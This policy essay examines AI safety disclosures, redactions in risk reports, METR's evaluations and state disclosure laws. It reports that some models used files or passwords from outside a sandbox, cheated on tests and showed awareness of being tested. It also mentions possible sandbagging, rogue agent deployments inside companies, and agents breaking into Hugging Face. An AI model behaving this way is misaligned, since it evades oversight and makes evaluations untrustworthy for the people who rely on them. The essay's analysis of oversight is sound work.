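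### Cyber scores and what they measure

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. The newer model therefore found about 10% more flaws and missed 44% fewer, or about 190 compared with 342. Readers can calculate these figures because Anthropic published the size of the test along with both scores.

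They also need to know how old the flaws were, because a model may remember a published flaw from its training. OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. *Path to Astra* reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material, so it built a second test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public only between June and August 2026. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI didn't describe these two flaws, which it was reporting to the software's maintainers.

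OpenAI also noted that these results came from a special access setting, not the version most customers use. Without that note, readers could overestimate what an ordinary user can do.

Anthropic also cites an unnamed security firm's claim that other leading models missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Readers can't ask the firm which models it tried or how hard it tried with them. The firm may have good commercial reasons to stay anonymous, but publishing its name wouldn't help anyone attack a computer.

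Even a complete set of scores gives only a lower limit on what a model can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and a typical run cost $168. AISI tested a version without the protections against cyberattacks that public versions have, and thought the model could probably do more than the published results showed. Anyone who had taken scores on the tests that existed before Zero Energy as the limit of the model's abilities would have underestimated it.

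Models can also behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything else. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Anthropic also reported that the 5.2 models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and acknowledged that this made their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

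OpenAI disclosed a similar problem with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) worried that the model might have deliberately done badly on the biology tests, although he had no specific evidence of this. If OpenAI had published the scores without mentioning the model's awareness, readers would have had less reason to ask whether it had done so.

Some errors are found only after publication. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected figures in the GPT-6 Astra card because it had set up a health test wrongly. It recorded the correction in a public change log, along with the removal of a confusing chart. The log lets readers tell a correction from a quiet deletion. If a company replaces a card without logging the change, only someone who kept the old copy can find out what changed.

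### Scores without a stated threshold

Several of these results are hard to interpret because the developer hasn't said what result would have been bad. OpenAI says it has no threshold yet for a worrying result in its simulated laboratory exercise. The numbers in Anthropic's biology results went up, and Mowshowitz complained that he couldn't tell what higher number would have led Anthropic to declare the model more dangerous, though he agreed with Anthropic's decision.

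Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the biology threshold in words, as the ability to replace rare experts, rather than as a score. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of it, "with some uncertainty". The description explains what worries the company, but two careful readers could look at the same scores and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

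Unclear thresholds were common well before these cards. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, assessed twelve companies' frameworks for managing severe risks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Companies generally failed to put a number on the risk they would accept or to specify what abilities would make them pause development. One criterion was whether a company published its risk models, meaning its accounts of how harm could come about. A company could leave out dangerous details, such as a plan for an attack, and still score well.

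These scores are for written policies, and a company with a poor framework might still test its models well. Some of the frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since the study. But the study helps explain why cards with plenty of numbers can still leave readers unsure how worried to be. If the framework doesn't say how much risk is too much, readers have no definite limit to compare the card's test scores with.

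A system card can also leave out risks that fall outside its scope. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 stayed below its threshold for automated research. He cited METR's estimate, published a few days earlier, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. But that estimate was for a system Anthropic calls Model 4, and Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. The estimate therefore doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.2, though it does show that a released model's card may be a poor guide to the risk from the systems a company uses itself.

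### A long card without a public model

In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations. People outside those organisations needed to know what such a model could do, because another developer might soon release something similar. Most customers couldn't buy the model, so they didn't need the card to make a purchasing decision.

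The card included plenty that was unfavourable to Anthropic, such as the model's new ways of cheating on tests and the disagreement among staff about whether it could replace a junior researcher. But most readers couldn't try the model, so they had to rely on Anthropic and the few outsiders with access. Even an unredacted copy wouldn't have helped them much in assessing the safety officer's judgement about automated research, because there was probably no fuller explanation to redact.

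A year earlier, people could use some new models that had no such document. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available, calling it experimental, and published the model card weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available.

Outsiders could at least dispute OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1. If a new model is clearly weaker than one the developer has already tested, repeating every dangerous-capability evaluation may be a waste of time. But readers would need some evidence that GPT-4.1 was weaker in biology and hacking, since a model can be worse overall and better at one dangerous task. A page with a few comparison scores would have been enough.

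The late Gemini card and the missing GPT-4.1 card also show why it matters when a card is published. People deciding whether to trust Gemini in its first weeks had no card to read, a gap that someone who looked only at the finished card would not have found.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026 covers February to July. It includes the unreleased Model 2, which was more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk report* (2026). A product's system card would normally not mention such a model.

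The financial platform Webull reports that Anthropic's updated safety policy requires it to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports, so readers should at least be able to tell when Anthropic has cut something from the full version. Anthropic removed one incident from the August report entirely. It also withheld some weaknesses in its internal monitoring because it thought describing them could show how to evade the monitoring.

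With one incident missing, readers who count incidents to see whether things are getting better or worse will get a total that is at least one too low. They also can't tell whether the missing incident was more serious than the others. It might have been trivial but easy to copy, or serious and hard to describe safely. Anthropic could have narrowed the possibilities without describing what happened, for example by stating how severe the incident was, whether anyone was harmed and whether the company had fixed the cause.

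Anthropic did publish other embarrassing facts. Developers often have a model write out its reasoning, and many safety researchers want to keep that reasoning out of the scores used in training, because a model rewarded for reassuring thoughts may learn to hide worrying ones. Anthropic disclosed that the reasoning had accidentally influenced these scores in an estimated 2.7% of training episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It called this a lower bound and aimed to bring the rate below 0.1%. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of periodic risk reports, but the August report changed his mind. He wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as these, but would not have expected Anthropic to reveal them all.

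The ratings in the report are harder to learn from than the incidents. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither went above "low". The rating for the risk of its models acting against people's interests in high-stakes settings went from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. Readers who saw only the two labels might think Anthropic had measured an increase in danger.

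The other change, to the rating for known chemical and biological weapons, followed the discovery that biological classifiers had been off for about 133 million exchanges between contractors and Claude over eleven months. That is an average of about 2,700 exchanges for each person with access.

Those numbers measure how many conversations went unprotected, not how much misuse occurred. The contractors were giving feedback to improve the models, and presumably most of their conversations had nothing to do with weapons. But because logging was off too, it would be harder to find out afterwards whether anyone had misused the models.

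Keeping the gap secret could protect people only until the repair in April. The February report's claim that real-time classifiers protected Opus 4.6 then went uncorrected for up to four more months, until the August report. A short correction after the repair would have told readers about the gap sooner without helping an attacker.

In February, though, Anthropic apparently hadn't noticed the gap, so its full report had nothing about it to redact. The new rule on disclosing redactions would therefore have made no difference. A reviewer comparing the public and private versions would have found the same mistaken claim in both.

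Before publishing in August, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked it to check the draft for misstatements, omissions and excessive redactions. This review at least went beyond comparing two versions of the text. It took 24 minutes, and the model's output began with a note that, as a Claude model, it had a conflict of interest in assessing Anthropic's work. In February, a simpler check might have found the problem. Someone could have sent a forbidden question through a contractor's account to see whether the classifier blocked it.

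## Who decides what is redacted, and who can check?

A developer normally decides what to cut from its own system cards and risk reports. Readers of the public version can't judge the cuts because they can't see what is missing, but an external evaluator that has read the full version can judge them and publish its opinion without revealing what was cut.

Suppose a risk report contains the sentence "We trained the new model with [redacted] times as much computing power as the old one, so we expect it to behave similarly." The missing number could be 1.5 or 50. An evaluator who has seen it can confirm that only a number is missing, that a competitor would want it, and that it is small enough to support the developer's argument. Readers will probably care most about the last point, because it lets them judge whether they would still accept the conclusion if they could read the whole report.

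### METR's four criteria

In October 2025 Anthropic gave METR the full and redacted versions of a risk report and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. The report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR judged the redactions on four criteria, set out in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

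The first criterion is scope, or what kind of material is missing and how much. The second, justification, is whether the evaluator agrees with the developer's public reasons for the cuts. The third, the balancing test, is whether the cuts are a reasonable compromise between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency. The fourth, materiality, is whether any of the missing text bears on the evaluator's disagreements with the report. In practice, METR applied materiality more broadly and also pointed out cuts that mattered to claims it agreed with.

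A redaction can pass some of these tests and fail others. The number in the invented sentence might be a real trade secret and also the only evidence for the developer's claim. Readers would then have good reason not to accept the claim on the developer's word alone, even though the developer had a good reason to withhold the number.

### The reviews of October 2025 and March 2026

METR found the October cuts fairly small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how the models differed between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred, so readers could be reasonably sure that Anthropic had removed nothing else. METR also accepted Anthropic's reasons for the cuts, which were to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. It thought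 publishing the missing details would have done little for transparency or safety and might have done some harm.

Some of the missing information was material, though. Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that its conclusions about Opus 4 also applied to Opus 4.1. Part of its evidence was an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as extra computing power. METR thought Anthropic was right to keep the estimate private but asked it to summarise what it had removed. The final report therefore told readers that METR had seen such an estimate, so they know that METR's opinion depends partly on a figure they haven't seen.

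METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and published the questions without the answers. One of its follow-up questions was whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. Readers can therefore see what METR asked and complain if it missed something important.

In March 2026 METR applied the same criteria to a report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic had cut five passages and given a reason for each in a footnote, citing "intellectual property protection" for four and "public safety reasons" for one. METR had quibbles with two of these labels. It thought one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. For the passage cut for public safety, it would also have cited operational security, which usually means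 keeping an organisation's own defences secret.

METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. None of the missing text had a large influence on METR's conclusions.

These corrections are minor, but without them readers couldn't tell why a passage is missing. They also show that Anthropic made four of the five cuts to protect its business and one to protect the public.

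METR checked the marked redactions in the report, but it didn't assess whether the report should have included Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions. In those answers, Anthropic said that its scan for training environments that might reward a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of them. A basic check by people suggested that these environments were no worse than the rest. Anthropic also admitted to problems with a test of whether the model could secretly carry out harmful side tasks. The model was probably worse at this than the report claimed, which is reassuring, but the problems made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

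The public knows about both problems because METR described them in its review. A check of the redactions alone would have missed them, since they weren't in the full report either. It would also have missed the staff questionnaire that METR criticised in May 2026, which came from a separate private document. A developer could therefore get a perfect score for its redactions while leaving much of its evidence in files that the report never quotes.

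A developer could also have an evaluator approve one text and then publish another. METR reviewed two drafts of the Opus 4.6 report and promised an updated review if the public version changed in any way that affected its opinions.

### Four companies and one redaction statement

For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which METR published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to stop.

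In a short statement near the top of the report, METR said that no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The statement covers only materiality, but a busy reader deciding whether to trust the conclusions probably needs that more than the other three criteria.

The companies could decide what private information about them appeared, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole. They received a draft a week before publication, only as notice. METR considered this a clear improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some of its reports for approval.

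METR also acknowledged weaknesses in the process. Any company could leave the project without METR telling anyone, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. To keep good relations with the companies, METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

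Leaving out a claim you can't defend is ordinary good practice, though an evaluator with no relationship to protect might have tried harder to find out whether it was true. Avoiding comparisons was probably a greater loss to the public, since people seem to use rankings more readily than raw data, as they did for chemical emissions.

### The dispute over publication rights

By September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. They still had to agree on what the evaluators could publish, and in October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over it because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets.

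Later that week Anthropic announced its terms with METR, and Reuters described them in a story carried by NDTV. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. Another said the main difficulty was that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging the risk.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access, each with its own publication rights:

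| Level | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Its findings without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge | None named |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as the second level | METR |

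Six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, the design of the models or legally privileged information. The exclusion of privileged information could matter after an accident, because a company that investigates through its lawyers may be able to keep some of the results privileged.

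Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. For example, METR could write that it thought Anthropic had removed a passage to avoid embarrassment. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact carefully, although METR was reluctant to contest redactions in the spring, which suggests that it wouldn't do so publicly very often.

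SecureBio had weaker rights. As a first-level evaluator, it needed Anthropic's permission to publish. In October it was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, having already published a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic's safety reasons for redaction are strongest in biology, so some extra caution makes sense. But the second level would already let Anthropic remove dangerous details. Requiring approval for the whole review mainly adds the power to block things that aren't dangerous, such as a finding that Anthropic's tests were poor. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

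An evaluator's access to a model is separate from its right to publish what it finds. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed a different set of three levels, which describes only access. At the lowest level, evaluators can ask a model questions and read its answers, but they have little information about how the developer built it. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings and train it further. An evaluator with the highest level of access could still have no right to publish anything. Palisade was in nearly the opposite position when it tested OpenAI's o3, because it could publish what it liked but knew little more about the model than any customer did.

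### METR's assessment of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October. According to passages quoted by Mowshowitz, METR had access to the scores of unreleased models, figures on the computing power used in training, staff numbers, internal surveys, and records of how much code people and AI agents produced. It interviewed about 15 key staff on agreed subjects that excluded the most sensitive ones. Two of Anthropic's leading researchers on this question collected data for METR and often met with its team. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

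METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this figure and wouldn't have been surprised if the true value were 1.3 or 3. Its main public evidence was Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the figure in the system card for Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, was 1.7. METR's was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

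*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index measures tasks that are easy to mark, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, mostly to AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because people gave little thought to them and individual productivity isn't the same as company-wide progress. It saw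 no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its understanding had changed several times as it received more information.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the public version. METR stated that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

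METR wrote that, as a result, the public would have to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal given the stakes. Other experts couldn't weigh the evidence themselves or compare it with what they knew from elsewhere.

METR's earlier reviews dealt with redactions to Anthropic's own reports, and the missing text mostly hadn't mattered to METR's conclusions. This time Anthropic redacted METR's report, removing text that mattered a great deal. METR's redaction statement gives Anthropic's reason, which was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, but doesn't indicate whether METR agreed.

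It is harder to take an evaluator's word for ambiguous evidence than for a simple fact. If the secret is a number, any honest evaluator who sees it will report the same thing. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own staff disagreed about what it meant. An equally competent team might have reached a different conclusion from the same files. A second evaluator with the same access could show how much the conclusion depends on METR's interpretation, without anyone having to publish more.

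Readers still have some reasons to believe METR. Its team hadn't expected a large acceleration, so the private evidence was apparently strong enough to change their minds. METR also published a conclusion unfavourable to Anthropic, even though Anthropic had the right to redact evidence. After comparing the public and private versions of the August risk report, METR said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News.

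Outsiders also can't settle whether Anthropic has reached its own danger level, AI that could compress two years of progress into one, because Anthropic has withheld much of the evidence they would need. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was, just short of that level. Given METR's range of uncertainty, the true figure could easily be on either side. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

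### Anthropic's defence of the cuts

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carried his full statement. He accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. But he thought it would be wrong to reveal exactly what was driving the acceleration, because the information was commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off and said Anthropic was still assessing the pros and cons.

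A company that has found out how to double its pace has a genuine commercial reason to keep the method from competitors, and Anthropic was also preparing for what could be the largest stock market listing ever. But that is a reason to protect Anthropic rather than the public. The listing also gave the company an interest in how investors saw its progress. There is no evidence that this influenced any of the cuts, but readers can't rule it out without seeing what was cut.

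The roadmap argument, which is about safety, is the better of the two. It assumes that rivals don't already know what is in the missing passages, that they could use the information, and that their faster progress would make the world more dangerous. The last assumption is plausible if some rivals are less careful than Anthropic. The first is more doubtful for OpenAI, which is working towards its own automated AI researcher, than for smaller companies with enough computing power to copy a method but not to discover it.

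McCandlish's argument is a good reason to withhold a training technique or a description of how Anthropic divides work between people and AI, but it would be a weaker reason to withhold evidence that shows only the size of the acceleration, since METR had already published its estimate. Rivals also learned from the public version that AI assistance seems to work, that extra computing power wasn't the explanation, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck ahead. For a well-funded competitor, knowing that an approach works may be a large part of the roadmap.

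A more general problem is that the argument for redaction gets stronger as the danger grows. The more AI speeds up research, the more a rival would gain from knowing how, and the more evidence a developer could justify withholding from the public.

That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it only justifies withholding the evidence from people who could use it to build AI. A legislator or a government specialist bound to confidentiality could read all 100 pages without speeding up a competitor. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if the report would not be released otherwise. He supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest.

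The secrecy could also have a time limit. The Frontier Model Forum suggests 12 months as a possible period for keeping a model's weaknesses private. AI changes quickly, so a description of how Anthropic worked in October 2026 may soon be of little use to rivals. If Anthropic agreed to publish the missing evidence after a year or two, unless METR thought it was still dangerous, readers could eventually check whether METR had judged it well.

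McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood in relation to its safety policy. That analysis could restore some of the missing evidence, but Anthropic would choose which, so readers would want METR to say whether the selection was fair.

### Stronger terms for evaluators

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposed terms for this kind of work less than two months before METR's assessment appeared. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work there continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months.

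They would let the developer see each report beforehand and give it a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also tell readers whether any redaction was material. The developer would then have to publish which recommendations it intended to adopt and how. If it ignored a serious problem, the evaluator could take the problem to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The most serious unresolved problems would go to a government body.

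The November assessment met some of these conditions. METR controlled its own conclusions and told readers that the redactions were material. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. McCandlish said the project was separate from the embedded programme and had started well before it, so METR's six embedded employees may be able to publish more under their October terms.

Limiting what a developer may redact may not help much, because even a narrow right can cover most of the evidence. If the agreement lets a developer redact only its most valuable research methods, and the question is how those methods have changed the pace of its work, nearly everything important could qualify. Better drafting won't solve that. Giving someone else the full text helps more, as Charnock and colleagues propose when a serious concern goes to the board or a government body.

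Evaluators embedded in a company can also lack evidence before anything is redacted, and a more permissive redaction policy would not give them that evidence. The first embedded assessment, in March 2026, went fairly well. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

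### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported that this had raised concerns among experts about independence. A developer that dislikes one evaluator's report can invite a different evaluator next time, but an evaluator can get access to Anthropic's unreleased models only from Anthropic.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by relying on donations and accepting no payment for its work. According to Scripps News, AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens (credits for running them), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. This is better than a fee, because METR could still pay its staff if a company withdrew this support. But they would have much less to study, and METR has admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected decisions in the spring. A legal duty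 to hire an auditor, which Illinois has adopted, doesn't fully solve the problem if the developer still picks the auditor.

Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders already inspect companies on site in other industries, including banking and nuclear power. Banking is a fair comparison in some ways. Bank examiners read confidential records and talk to staff, and the public doesn't see most of what they find. Depositors have long relied on the examiners' judgement without reading the evidence, so secrecy alone doesn't make an outside check worthless. US national banks also pay fees that fund their federal supervision, which suggests that who pays an evaluator may matter less than who can dismiss it.

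METR has far less power than a bank examiner, so the comparison is much less fair here. A bank can't decide which records its examiner may see, negotiate what happens to the findings, or end the examination because it is going badly. If the examiner finds a dangerous practice, the supervisor can order the bank to stop. METR can only report its findings and hope that somebody acts, so a redaction weakens its work far more than confidentiality weakens a bank examiner's.

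## What must AI developers publish by law?

As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires AI developers to publish their safety test results. California has required summaries since January 2026, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. All three state laws also require developers to send some information to officials in confidence. Under European Union rules, the regulator receives much more information than the public does.

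### What goes to the public and what goes to officials

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote New York's RAISE Act along the same lines. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of both. New York's law does not cover companies that only use or build on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

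A large developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If it makes an important change to the framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also has to publish a report by the time it releases a new model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information counts as the report.

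These rules would make it harder for developers to publish a card late, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or not at all, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1. The state laws have no exception for experimental releases. Whether a model counts as frontier depends on the computing power used to train it, which outsiders often can't check.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter gives the AI Office a full report on each such model by the time it puts the model on the European market. The developer publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

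| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025 |
| **The public gets** | The framework; summaries of risk assessments and results at release | The same | The same, plus a redacted copy of each annual audit | Summaries of the framework and model report, if necessary to assess or reduce serious risks |
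| **Only an authority gets** | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | The same, but incident reports within 72 hours | The same as New York | The full framework and model report; reports of serious incidents |
| **Grounds for redaction** | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | The same | Keeping safeguards effective; sensitive commercial information |
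| **Must the developer explain a cut?** | Yes, as far as the reason for the cut allows | The same | The same | The Code's rule on publication doesn't require it |
| **How long it keeps the full text** | Five years | Five years | Five years; audit reports for as long as a model is deployed, plus five years | At least ten years |

### What the redaction clauses miss

The state laws allow only redactions that are "necessary" on one of the listed grounds, which don't include embarrassment or fear of a lawsuit. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". Anthropic's footnotes to its report on Opus 4.6, which gave a reason for each of five cuts, would probably meet this requirement. A vaguer note might also meet it if a clear one would reveal the removed material.

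Developers can omit a result more easily by leaving it out of the summaries the laws require than by redacting it. Suppose a developer runs ten hacking tests and one gives an alarming result. It has to explain the omission if it blacks out the result in its report, but not if its summary says only that the tests were reassuring overall, because then it hasn't redacted anything.

SB 53 limits this trick by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's claim in February 2026 that real-time classifiers protected Opus 4.6 might be exempt, if the company had reasonable grounds to believe it. SB 53 doesn't expressly require a developer to correct such a statement after learning that it was wrong. The gap in the classifiers probably wasn't a reportable incident either, because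 the law's categories all require death, injury or a catastrophe, except for one that covers models that deceive their developer to get around controls.

In California, a developer must keep what it redacts for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later, but no state official receives it automatically. New York originally planned to go further. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version that gave the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to unredacted safety protocols. It also required annual independent audits and a published audit report. The rewritten Act has neither requirement.

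The penalties are modest. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois up to $3 million for repeat violations. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. Only the state attorney general can sue, so a resident who suspects an improper redaction has to persuade that office to act.

Developers can also face penalties for breaking their own frameworks. If a framework promises to mark every redaction, the state can enforce that promise, which gives the developer a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that alongside its main safety policy the company had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that had no binding provisions on internal use. Mowshowitz writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

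### Illinois's auditors

The law firm Akerman argued that neither California nor New York yet had a clear way to verify that a developer was following its own framework. Illinois tries to provide one with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the first in any state to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including the unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid notes or copies.

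The audit checks compliance with the whole section of the law that contains the publication duties, the ban on misleading statements and the limits on redaction. An auditor could therefore conclude that a redaction wasn't necessary, or that a public claim didn't match the private evidence. METR has done similar work by agreement with Anthropic, but in Illinois a developer that refuses an audit can be fined.

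The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although the Illinois General Assembly banned financial stakes between the two and any payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor also checks only compliance, and a developer could fully comply with a poor framework.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials get the redacted copy too, and the law gives them access to the report on request, but again "with redactions". The law also exempts from public-records requests "any unredacted version" of the report that officials hold, so the drafters apparently expected them to hold one sometimes. As written, the law gives a private auditor a clearer right to the full text than it gives the state.

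### Why the public can't request the state's copies

Anyone can normally request a state agency's records, but all three states exempt incident reports and assessments of the risk from internal use. The California Legislature explained that releasing these "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Without an exemption, a rival could also request a developer's confidential account of its newest model, and developers would probably write as little as possible.

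But the exemptions cover whole reports, so a page on a company's staffing gets the same protection as a description of how to evade its monitoring. Unlike the AI laws, the chemical-safety compromise of 2000 provided reading rooms where anyone could see the full accident estimates.

New York's exemption may also contain a drafting error. It covers internal-use assessments made under section 1421 of the Act, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, though someone seeking the records could argue that it doesn't cover them.

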